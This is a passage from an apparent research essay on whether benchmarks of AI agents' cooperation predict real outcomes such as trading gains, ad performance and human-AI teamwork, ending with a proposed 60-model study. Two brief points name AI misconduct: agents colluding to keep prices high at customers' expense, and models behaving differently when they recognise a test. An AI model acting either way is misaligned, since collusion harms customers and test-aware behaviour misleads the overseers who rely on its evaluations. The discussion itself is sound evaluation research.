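It is also unclear how much of the behaviour comes from models rather than people. Owners write the files that set an agent's character and topics, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a programmable persona. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate agents acting on their own from those prompted by a person. An agent that follows OpenClaw's schedule should post at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by their mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5,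 regular enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1.0, irregular enough to suggest human prompting.

A 44-hour shutdown gave some support to this measure. Owners had to log their agents back in afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which fits with people actively running them. Two other signs of human involvement, promotional content and features of the owner's account, had almost no association with timing. Ning Li takes this to mean that the signs reflect different aspects of human influence. It could equally be a failure of convergent validity, which would make the 54.8% less certain.

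### People working with AI

Studies of people working with AI offer better outcomes to predict, because each person has a task and a reason to finish it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed results from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a model's help. Participants' success rates rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

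*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses a statistical model that gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. It reports that separate abilities predicted the answers better than a single one, by a margin about five times its standard error. People who were better at inferring what others know and think also did better with AI, but not alone. For people with no such skill, the estimated benefit of AI was about zero (−0.07), but the interval ran from −0.84 to 0.70, so AI could still have helped or harmed them.

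This is close to the evidence that a cooperation benchmark needs, except that the ability measured is the person's rather than the model's. The study provides little evidence on whether models differ in how well they work with people, because it compared only two, and the generally stronger one helped more. Researchers could reverse the design by having several dozen models each work with many people, then estimating each model's solo and collaborative abilities.

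*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 MMLU questions into conversations between a person and a model. It found that a model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict the accuracy of a person using it. This is a good reason to distrust solo scores as forecasts of joint performance, but it does not show that solo scores rank models wrongly, because the study tested only two models.

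*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) provides the most independent outcome. Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to design advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o, without telling them which. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose pictures in the same workspace. They then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where the ads received about 4.9 million views.

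Workers with an AI partner produced 50% more ads each. Human raters preferred the text from human-AI teams and the pictures from all-human teams, and their ads performed about equally well in the field. A judge who read only the text would have overrated the teams with AI. Measuring clicks avoids that mistake, but click counts are noisy. Each ad had about 2,500 views, so at a 1% click rate it would get 25 clicks, give or take 5 by chance. Because every agent ran on GPT-4o, the experiment can't show whether a benchmark predicts differences between models.

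Whether a human-AI team counts as a success also depends on what it is compared with. Ju and Aral cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments in which people with AI outperformed people alone on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same review for its finding of negative synergy, meaning that the teams did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

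### Agents that trade real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing to a field trial of agents dealing with one another. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then had $100 and an agent that advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without asking the employee for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

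Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time but did not carry out their deals. In two of the four markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This let Anthropic compare results for the same person and the same item under different models.

Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The owners did not notice the difference, and rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06 on a scale where 4 means that a deal favoured neither side.

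This outcome is real, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. But the comparison covers only two models from one company, so Opus's advantage could come from general capability, cooperative ability or any other difference between them.

Price is also a poor measure of cooperation. Suppose a seller would accept $30 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $60. Any price in between leaves them $30 better off in total, and the price affects only how they split that gain. A seller's agent that gets $58 has bargained well, but at the buyer's expense. The number of deals is a closer measure of cooperation, but a completed deal can be a bad one, as when an agent in the real market bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

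Researchers can test many more models in a market if they simulate the people in it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) has agents bargain as buyers and sellers over products from a data set of real goods. But nobody owns or wants the goods being traded, so the result is another test score rather than a real-world outcome.

### Deployed teams and incident reports

Companies that use teams of agents could record which jobs customers accepted, how often a person had to step in, and what went wrong when one agent handed work to another. No public data set seems to link such records to the models that did the work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) comes closest. It covers 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, where systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be useful. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks in general, but the cases do not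 compare many models on the same work, and most of the outcomes concern human users rather than other agents.

Unlike sales figures, incident reports are often directly about agents behaving badly towards others, but they omit everything that went well. If one model has 10 reported incidents in a million conversations and another has 5 in a hundred thousand, the second has fewer incidents but five times the rate. Outsiders rarely know the number of conversations. The counts are also small, and a count of 10 varies by about 3 through chance alone. Some incidents reflect the operator's intentions more than the model's tendencies, as when the operators described in *When Agents Talk* set up agents to spread spam.

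### Why the outcomes are hard to collect

A firm that records outcomes has little reason to publish them. The records can reveal its customers' business and its own failures, and competitors could use them to choose a better model for free. Most public results therefore come from experiments by universities and AI developers. Experiments with people are expensive, so they use only one or two models. That is too few to test how well a benchmark predicts an outcome, because a correlation across two models is always 1 or −1 unless they tie.

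Models also change faster than outcomes accumulate. Ju and Aral's participants worked with GPT-4o in October 2024, and the ads ran the following January and February. By April 2026, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the main models behind the agents on MoltBook. A firm that waits two years to see whether its agents kept their customers will learn about models it no longer uses. Agents can also disappear. Three-quarters of the MoltBook agents that Ning Li first classified as autonomous were missing from the longer observation period.

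Outcomes also depend on the software around the model. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), small changes to agents' search and negotiation rules led to meaningful differences in results. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) concludes from 1,258 human-AI teams that the match between a person's personality and the agent's also matters. Project Deal offers some evidence the other way, since telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices. But all its agents used the same software. If firms give their best models better tools and more careful instructions, a comparison of deployments would attribute the resulting gains to the model.

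Since human marking is slow, many studies use language models to score the outcome, as Li and colleagues did on MoltBook. Suppose one judge model's bias toward long, polite replies accounts for 20% of the variance in each of a cooperation benchmark and an outcome. The two would correlate at 0.2 even if they had nothing else in common. Controlling for a capability index scored by exact answers would not remove this correlation, so it would look like evidence of incremental validity.

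The hardest obstacle is that most outcomes depend on general capability. If a benchmark and an outcome each correlate at 0.80 with capability and at 0.70 with each other, capability alone explains 64% of the variance in the outcome, and adding the benchmark raises that to 65%. An outcome that depends less on capability would leave more for the benchmark to predict, but it would be harder to find, because a more capable agent has an advantage in nearly any job that people pay for.

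### Who gains from cooperation

Even when an outcome is well recorded, researchers still have to decide whose gain counts. Two agents that sell the same product could cooperate to keep prices high, which would profit their owners at their customers' expense. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists a related danger inside a single organisation, where agents that agree too readily reinforce each other's errors and create a false consensus. A benchmark that rewards agreement would score such agents highly.

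The owners may also disagree about what they want. In Project Deal, one employee asked his agent to be nice because the other traders were colleagues, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". An agent that gives way will look bad at cooperation if the criterion is its owner's profit, but it may look good if the criterion is the gain of everyone in the market. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists properties such as altruism and coerciveness without saying whether they are desirable, since that depends on an agent's other properties and on where it works. A benchmark builder who wants to predict an outcome has to decide what counts as desirable.

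### Justifying a benchmark without a criterion

The builder can reply that real-world outcomes are not the only evidence. Engineers trust wind-tunnel tests without waiting for crashes because they understand how air flows over a wing and can change the wing's shape and observe the effect. For AI agents, the theory would be the network of expected relations that Freiesleben recommends for defining a construct, and controlled experiments would serve the same purpose as wind-tunnel tests.

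The Cooperative AI Foundation's proposal follows this plan. Researchers would study one property of an agent at a time, such as whether it keeps commitments that leave it worse off. They would first test how changing the property affects the outcome when agents interact, then measure how strongly each model shows it. In the Foundation's example, a simulated society, agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Such experiments need few models. For example, Yadav and colleagues learned more about o3 by automating its replies than by comparing it with seven other models.

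This reply is good, particularly for risks that have not yet materialised, where real-world outcomes would come too late to be useful. But the experimental outcome usually comes from a simulation, and the Foundation itself warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Simulations also don't show how large an effect would be once owners, software and customers are involved.

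One gap remains, because a property can cause an outcome without helping to predict it. Working brakes prevent accidents, but they don't help anyone predict which new car will crash, because all new cars have them. Likewise, keeping commitments could be essential to good teamwork while today's models all do it about equally well. An experiment would then show that keeping commitments matters, but a benchmark for it wouldn't help a buyer choose between models. The sceptic's fourth premise is about that choice, so only a comparison across models can settle it.

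### A criterion study that researchers could run

Project Deal could be enlarged into such a comparison. Before trading starts, 60 people would each state privately what they want to sell and buy, the lowest price they would accept and the highest they would pay. The outcome of each deal would be the two owners' joint gain, calculated as the buyer's highest price minus the seller's lowest. The bicycle in the earlier example would count as $30 whatever it sold for, and a deal would count as a loss if the seller's lowest price was above the buyer's highest. The researchers would report separately how the owners shared the gain, so that hard bargaining would not be mistaken for cooperation.

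The study would use 60 models, three from each of 20 developers, released within a few months of each other. Sixty copies of the market would run in parallel. Every market would include all 60 models, and each model would represent each person once across the markets, so each model would face the same partners and handle the same goods. A random draw at the end would decide which market's deals people carry out, which gives them a reason to state honest prices. Afterwards, people would say which purchases they regret, as a check on those prices. Anthropic's market took a week, so the study would finish before the models went out of date.

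Each model needs 60 turns because the result of a single turn is mostly luck. If the choice of model explains 5% of the variance in one person's result, the average over 60 turns has a reliability of 0.76.

All the agents would run on identical software with identical instructions. Before the trading, the researchers would measure four things for each model:

- its score on two cooperation benchmarks in different formats, neither marked by a language model, averaged into one score
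- its score on a capability index without tests that involve other agents or simulated customers
- its release date
- its result when one copy, working alone, sees everybody's prices and matches buyers with sellers, which serves as a solo baseline

The analysis would predict each model's average joint gain from the last three measures, then add the cooperation score and see how much the prediction improves. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* offers a template. It fitted a statistical model to five model families and predicted the sixth, so a benchmark could not score well just by identifying a model's family. With only six families, its results were merely descriptive. The researchers would instead leave out one developer at a time and calculate intervals by resampling developers. To see how large a gain error alone can produce, they would repeat the analysis with several assumed reliabilities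 for the capability index, and with ordinary benchmarks in place of the cooperation scores.

Suppose that half of the variance remaining after the controls lies between developers, in both the cooperation scores and the outcomes. By the calculation used for related models in a bifactor study, 60 models from 20 developers would then provide as much information about the correlation as 40 independent ones (60 / (1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40). That gives an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.45. If the controls explain 36% of the variance in the outcome, adding a cooperation score with that correlation would raise the share explained to about 49%. But random error in both the cooperation scores and the outcomes would shrink the observed correlation. If the cooperation score has a reliability of 0.85, the true partial correlation would have to be about 0.65 for the study to have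 the same chance of detecting it. The study could therefore detect a strong link between a cooperation benchmark and the gains from trade, but finding none would not rule out a weaker link or a link with other outcomes.
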